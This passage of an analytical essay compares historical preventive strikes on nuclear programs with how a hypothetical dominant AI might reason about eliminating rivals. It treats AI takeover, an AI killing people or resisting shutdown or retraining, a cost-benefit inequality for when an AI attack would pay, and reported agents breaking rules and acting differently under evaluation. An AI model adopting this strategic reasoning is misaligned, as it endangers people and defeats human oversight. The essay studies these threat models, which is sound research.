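The growth of Iraq's nuclear program after the Osirak raid is a poor guide to how China would have responded. Mao had ordered a full effort in 1955, so he had much less room to expand his program than Saddam Hussein did. Robert Johnson was probably right that the Chinese would have rebuilt underground, since fear of an attack was enough to make them start digging an underground plutonium plant near Chongqing in the late 1960s.

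Kahuta most resembles Natanz, since both plants used centrifuges, which are quick to replace. An early raid would have achieved the most. By March 1984, when Indira Gandhi reportedly approved an attack, the plant may have been producing weapons-grade uranium for two years, and Pakistan could have stored some of it elsewhere. Fuhrmann thinks a raid might well have led to war between India and Pakistan. He also quotes an Indian fear that "the international community would condemn us." Condemnation probably worried Gandhi less than losing Trombay, but she could not ignore it because India depended on foreign loans.

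North Korea in 1994 offered the best targets, because American planners knew which buildings mattered. In China the Americans had misread one site and overlooked another. North Korea's small reactor had taken roughly six years to build, and a poor country would have rebuilt it slowly. A strike would still have missed any plutonium already separated, and perhaps the 25 kilograms in the fuel stored in the pond. The inspectors watching that fuel would almost certainly have had to leave, and North Korean technicians might then have dug out the rods and separated the plutonium in an improvised, unmonitored plant. Reiter quotes General Luck as saying that after a raid like Osirak the North Koreans "will be coming south."

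### Whether a delay would have been worth it

Advocates can justify a strike by the delay alone, since something else might end the program in the meantime. Suppose a program has a 5 percent chance each year of ending for an unrelated reason, such as a coup, a lost war or a deal. A two-year delay then has a 10 percent chance of becoming permanent, a five-year delay 23 percent, and a ten-year delay 40 percent. Iraq is the main example. Pollack's argument holds if the raid only slowed Saddam until he made the mistake of invading Kuwait.

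This reasoning is most persuasive for North Korea. Kim Il Sung died three weeks after Jimmy Carter's visit, and from 1995 a famine killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. A government in that condition would have struggled to replace a reprocessing plant and three reactors, but it did get centrifuges from Khan in the same decade.

After a strike, China would have had to rebuild during the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval that began in 1966 and shut down much of the country's industry. China's leaders protected the weapons program well enough to test a hydrogen bomb in 1967, but building a new diffusion plant in those years would have been much harder than running the existing one.

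A raid on Pakistan between 1981 and 1984 would have come before Khan's first known sale, to Iran in 1987. If it had broken up his organization, it might have prevented the Iranian nuclear crisis as well as some of Pakistan's bombs. But bombing one hall would not have destroyed the drawings and contacts that he sold. Khan could still have made his sales unless Pakistan had become so isolated, or so busy fighting India, that he could not travel and trade.

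Some advocates add that a strike deters other governments from seeking nuclear weapons. After the 2025 attack on Iran, the strategist Matthew Kroenig argued that leaders must now expect a secret weapons program to bring "a devastating confrontation with the Pentagon," as quoted in The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem*. Libya's decision to disarm nine months after the invasion of Iraq gives this some support, but the 1981 raid on Osirak gives it very little. After that raid, Pakistan went on enriching uranium, North Korea finished its reactor, Iran bought centrifuges, and Syria began building a reactor. According to Reiter, several governments learned from the raid to scatter and hide their plants.

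These possible gains have to be weighed against the damage from retaliation, which Israel largely escaped in 1981. Neither Iraq nor Syria could do much to Israel when it bombed them, but Pakistan could have hit Trombay, and North Korea could have shelled Seoul. A war on the scale that American commanders predicted for Korea would have killed far more people than all three arsenals have so far. However, the arsenals still exist, and one nuclear war would reverse that comparison.

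The case for bombing Yongbyon also depends on showing that a strike would have achieved more than the freeze did. The strike plan, as Ashton Carter described it, did not include the spent fuel pond, and bombing Yongbyon would not have affected the later uranium program. Advocates can answer that the freeze broke down while the fuel was still in North Korea, and that a strike that did bury the pond permanently would have kept its plutonium out of bombs.

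## Which of these constraints a dominant AI might not share

The American leaders who considered bombing Lanzhou and Yongbyon had much stronger forces than their rivals and expected a rival's bomb to reduce that advantage. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think a dominant AI could one day be in a similar position. They imagine a system or group of systems strong enough to impose its will on every rival, with goals its makers did not intend. People would have built it, so they could build another, which might oppose the first.

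*But why would the AI kill us?* argues that a humanity that has just built a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost any mental task, "has the potential to cough up another superintelligence". Even if people were no match for the first one, the second might be. The essay concludes that destroying humanity would probably be easier for the AI than preparing for whatever people built next, so the AI would do better to nip the problem in the bud. American officials used a similar image for the Chinese nuclear program in 1963, when they talked about strangling the baby in the cradle.

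No dominant AI exists, so any comparison with the three nuclear cases is conditional. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 40 percent of whom thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. It also cites a review of the evidence from the same year as the survey, whose author found it hard to be very confident either that such systems pose a large threat to human survival or that they pose none. The comparison does not depend on the AI being conscious, because companies train AI systems to carry out complex strategies, and these can do harm whether or not the system experiences anything.

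### Bostrom's argument

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, discussed this question in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He began with the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Some prominent intellectuals, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, advocated launching or threatening a first strike to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. The United States instead proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected it because other countries could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union and its allies.

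Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". He gives several reasons why a government with one might not use it, and argues that an AI might have none of those reasons.

A dominant AI might not share the human tendency to value each additional gain less than the last. Bostrom writes that a state will not normally risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of expanding tenfold. If its leaders value territory in proportion to its square root, for example, a country ten times as large is worth only about 3.2 times as much to them, so they need better than a 32 percent chance to accept the gamble. An AI that valued every unit of resources equally would accept anything above 10 percent. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter, applies the point to the Cold War, when each superpower feared losing its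 own territory more than it wanted the other's.

People also follow moral rules, or settle for a good enough outcome. They hesitate to take irreversible steps that nobody has tried before, since even successful revolutions often disappoint the people who start them. A superintelligence might foresee the consequences more clearly.

Human conspirators, unlike a single AI, also have to fear each other. If 60 members of a group of 100 seize power and shut out the rest, 35 of the 60 could then shut out the other 25. Members may therefore prefer to keep the rules that protect them all.

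Bostrom's last reason is that conquering the world by nuclear war would have caused appalling losses even during the American monopoly. A government with a far greater technological lead might be able to disarm every other country without killing anyone, and would be much more tempted to do so.

American restraint during the nuclear monopoly is weaker evidence than it looks of how people behave with a decisive advantage, because the monopoly may not have given the United States one. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on the book, one participant pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a great deal of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so a few atomic bombs would probably not have crippled it. *NSC 68* had reached a similar judgment in 1950.

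Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection in the same discussion. He agreed that a very fast jump in an AI's abilities could give it a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the rest of the world. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional. He thought governments would have time to react, and would be more likely to seize an economically dominant firm's assets than to let the firm take over the world's assets. Bostrom's argument therefore applies mainly to an AI that has already escaped the usual checks on its power, and whether any AI could escape them is a separate dispute.

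### The constraints one by one

The judgments below apply the eight constraints to a dominant AI. Each could change if the assumption beside it turned out to be false.

| Constraint | A dominant AI would probably | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Allied consent | Feel it less | It needs no human partners, and its copies share its goals |
| Civilian hostages | Drop it | Its goals give no weight to human lives |
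| Elections | Drop it | Nobody can still shut it down or retrain it |
| Legal and moral scruple | Feel it less | Its training left no firm prohibitions |
| Competing priorities | Feel it less | It has computing power to spare |
| Incomplete knowledge of targets | Still face it | People can build AI in places that are hard to find |
| Short-lived delay | Still face it | Its own lead is not growing quickly |
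| Retaliation | Feel it less | It can prevent or survive nuclear attacks |

Kennedy wanted Soviet help against China, and Clinton could not have fought in Korea without South Korean troops and bases. An AI that could run many copies of itself might not need help on that scale. One participant in the reading group cited the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires as evidence that a small group with better technology can win. Others replied that many local people joined the Spaniards and that European diseases did much of the damage. An AI might also need human allies before it became dominant, and they could refuse. If several AIs with different goals held power together, each would have to consider how the others would react.

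Fear for Seoul and Mumbai probably did more than anything else to prevent strikes on Yongbyon and Kahuta. An AI may have no population to lose. The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that this could also make a war harder to limit. In his model of the choice between limited and total war, each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side fights without limits, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Restraint is then the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to show it too. Shared conventions, such as sparing each other's cities, can reassure human enemies that the other side will hold back, because both have cities to lose. People and an AI might have no such convention.

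Seven weeks before an election, Lyndon Johnson decided against attacking China's nuclear program. An AI would face no voters, but if its makers could still switch it off or retrain it, it would have a comparable reason to keep their approval. Goldstein thinks a bargain over an off switch would be unusually hard to reach, because any concession by the AI would weaken it in the next dispute.

It is harder to predict whether a dominant AI would share legal and moral scruples. These played some part in the American decision on China, but an AI's scruples would have to come from its training. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* separates an AI's attitude to the result of a takeover from its attitude to the actions needed to achieve it. An AI that would like the result might still refuse to lie or kill for it.

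Current AI systems give some reason to doubt that such scruples would hold. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite reports of the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to earn reward. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, judged in its August report that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This shows weak respect for rules but is very different from trying to prevent people from building a rival. Good behavior in tests gives only limited reassurance, because the most advanced systems can often recognize a test and sometimes behave differently when they do.

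Johnson feared that attacking China would bring it into the Vietnam War, and Reagan tolerated Kahuta because he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. An AI with enough computing power could handle many problems at once. It might also rank a rival AI above other concerns, since a strong enough rival could interfere with any of the first AI's goals. But an AI short of computing power would have to choose how to use it.

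American analysts in 1964 misidentified the plant at Baotou and overlooked Jiuquan. A dominant AI could search far more photographs and records than they could. The most advanced AI systems today also require large data centers, which in size are more like the diffusion plant at Lanzhou than the centrifuge hall at Kahuta. But Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. An AI could never be sure it had found every group working on a rival, and some of the knowledge those groups needed would be in their heads.

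The same knowledge would limit how long the effects of an attack lasted. Robert Johnson thought that lasting damage to China's program would probably require killing its scientists. A dominant AI that destroyed data centers would face the same problem with AI researchers, which would give it a reason to kill them too. But the AI might not need to do lasting damage. If it were improving itself quickly, its lead over anything people built later might keep growing, and it would have little reason to attack at all. Its motive would be strongest if its progress had slowed and others could catch up.

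Retaliation might not constrain a dominant AI, since an AI that could impose its will on every rival could by assumption withstand their response. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it undermined other countries' ability to credibly threaten nuclear retaliation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes this as technically demanding, since the expected harm from retaliation would have to fall below a disastrous level. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks simple countermeasures might defeat even a superintelligence. Others reply that people guessing what a superintelligence could do are like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them.

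An AI with no citizens could still lose machines, power stations and chip factories in a nuclear war. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects people to resist rather than die passively as an AI expands its industry around them. He thinks the likely outcomes are relatively few deaths or extinction, rather than something in between.

### Reasons for restraint that might remain

A new superintelligence would probably need people to keep it running at first, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares acknowledge in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, according to a review in The Spectator. People operate the power stations, repair the data centers and make the chips. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, so a war there could cut off much of the supply. An AI that attacked people while it depended on them would damage its own supply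 of power and hardware. This protection would last only until machines could do the work, and an AI could wait until then to attack.

Other AIs might also restrain a dominant AI. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes a race in which the first AI able to improve itself pulls ahead and cripples rivals only slightly behind. In that scenario, the leading AI's first preventive strike would probably be against other AIs, which could hit back sooner than a new project started by people. If several AIs of similar strength survived, each might avoid a war that would leave it exposed to the rest. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that powerful agents with conflicting goals usually end up cooperating, avoiding conflict or ignoring each other. That gives people some hope, although AIs could also settle their differences in ways that harm people.

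Goldstein argues that people would struggle to predict the outcome of a war with AI because nobody has fought one, the weapons would be new, and both sides would have unfamiliar strengths and weaknesses. Much of this uncertainty would affect the AI too. Bostrom may be right that a superintelligence would be less confused than a human government, but it could still misjudge its chances, and a failed attack would probably lead people to destroy it. If its lead was growing, it would lose little by waiting, and its chances would improve.

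A dominant AI might also get most of what it wanted by bargaining. In the model Goldstein uses, an AI with a chance p of winning a war that destroys a share d of what is at stake can expect p(1 − d) from fighting, and people can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). Peace saves the share d, which the two sides can divide. If p is 50 percent and d is 20 percent, each side expects 40 percent from war, leaving 20 percent to bargain over. If p is 99 percent and d is 2 percent, the AI expects about 97 percent and people about 1 percent. A deal would still leave both better off, but people would get at most 3 percent.

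Such a deal would be hard to keep, because people might promise not to build another AI and later break the promise, much as a state can't easily promise not to exploit a new weapon. A dominant AI might be able to solve this by watching them. Surveillance good enough to find every rival project would also be good enough to check that people were keeping their word, and the AI could then stop a forbidden project without a wider attack. Another participant in the reading group suggested that a superintelligence could contain a dangerous new AI by interfering only with its hardware, without harming anyone. People would survive under such an arrangement, but they would be permanently supervised by a power they could not remove.

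Finally, a dominant AI might place some value on human lives. Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that even an AI misaligned enough to take over might care a little about keeping people alive, or might spare them because another powerful party would reward it for doing so. He still thinks it might kill many people if that made its takeover more likely to succeed, or if its goals favored killing them.

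### The strike inequality for an AI

The earlier rule for governments, V × s > w × C + P, weighed the likely value of a delay against the expected cost of a war (w × C) and the political cost (P). For a dominant AI, P falls to almost nothing if it needs no allies or voters, and C no longer includes civilian deaths for their own sake. Three other terms replace them:

V × s − B > w × C + D + H

V is now the value to the AI of staying without a rival, and B is how much of that value it could get peacefully, through a bargain or surveillance. D is what it would lose by stopping people from doing work such as running power stations and making chips. H is the weight it gives to human lives and to any rules it would break.

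The table uses invented numbers to show how the terms interact, with V set at 100. For the weak AI, success and effective retaliation each have a 50 percent chance. For the others, success has a 95 percent chance and effective retaliation has a 5 percent chance. The loss from retaliation is 80 in every case.

| Situation | Gain from attacking (V × s − B) | Cost (w × C + D + H) | Attack pays |
|---|---|---|---|
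| Weak and dependent on people | 50 − 0 = 50 | 40 + 60 + 0 = 100 | No |
| Self-sufficient, indifferent to people | 95 − 0 = 95 | 4 + 0 + 0 = 4 | Yes |
| Self-sufficient, with a good bargain available | 95 − 85 = 10 | 4 + 0 + 0 = 4 | Yes |
| Self-sufficient, with some concern for people | 95 − 0 = 95 | 4 + 0 + 10 = 14 | Yes |
| Self-sufficient, with both | 95 − 85 = 10 | 4 + 0 + 10 = 14 | No |

A good bargain and a little concern for human lives can together keep a dominant AI from attacking, because the bargain removes most of the reason to attack and the concern outweighs the rest. Without the bargain, an AI with only a little concern would still attack if the alternative were a serious risk of a rival. An AI that did not care about people at all would attack even with a good bargain, because it would still gain slightly more by attacking.

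The weak AI could move quickly from the first row to the second if it became self-sufficient before it had either a reliable bargain or any concern for people. People who saw this coming would have a reason to shut it down while they still could, and the AI might anticipate that. Rendall and colleagues describe this as a security dilemma, in which each side may have an incentive to strike first even if both would prefer to cooperate.

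The table also assumes that the AI acts on expected values. An AI with diminishing returns, as Bostrom thinks people have, would give more weight to the 5 percent chance of retaliation and might hold back in more cases.

### Where the analogy breaks down

A plant like Kahuta had one main purpose, and India could have destroyed it without damaging its own economy. A dominant AI would itself want much of what people could use to build a rival AI, including data centers, chip factories and power plants. It might therefore prefer to seize them rather than bomb them, and the nuclear cases offer little guidance on seizure.

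The bargaining models also apply only to a limited range of power. Goldstein limits his analysis to AI with roughly human-level power because the costs of conflict shrink as one side becomes vastly stronger. People who step on an anthill are not deterred by the ants and do not bargain with them. If a dominant AI were that far ahead, the inequality would depend almost entirely on H and on whether people were a threat to the AI.

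People could lose control without any AI attacking them or planning a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that companies, governments and individuals already have reasons to rely more on AI and to resist limits on it, and that these reasons will probably grow stronger as the systems improve. If people gradually handed over the economy and the state, a dominant AI might never face a decision like Johnson's in 1964, because nobody could build a rival without its help.

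The three nuclear cases are a closer guide to conflict between governments over AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that other countries may fear that an American government with a decisive advantage would threaten their survival, and be tempted to attack before it gets one. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* sees a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence, mainly because the sides could not trust each other to keep a bargain. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful, because China and the United States lead in AI and both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over a project that looks harmless. Their leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But Rendall and colleagues think this could change if one side's AI were plainly improving itself very fast, since Kennedy accepted some risk of nuclear war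 over the missiles in Cuba. A government in that position would still have to consider its own cities, allies and voters.
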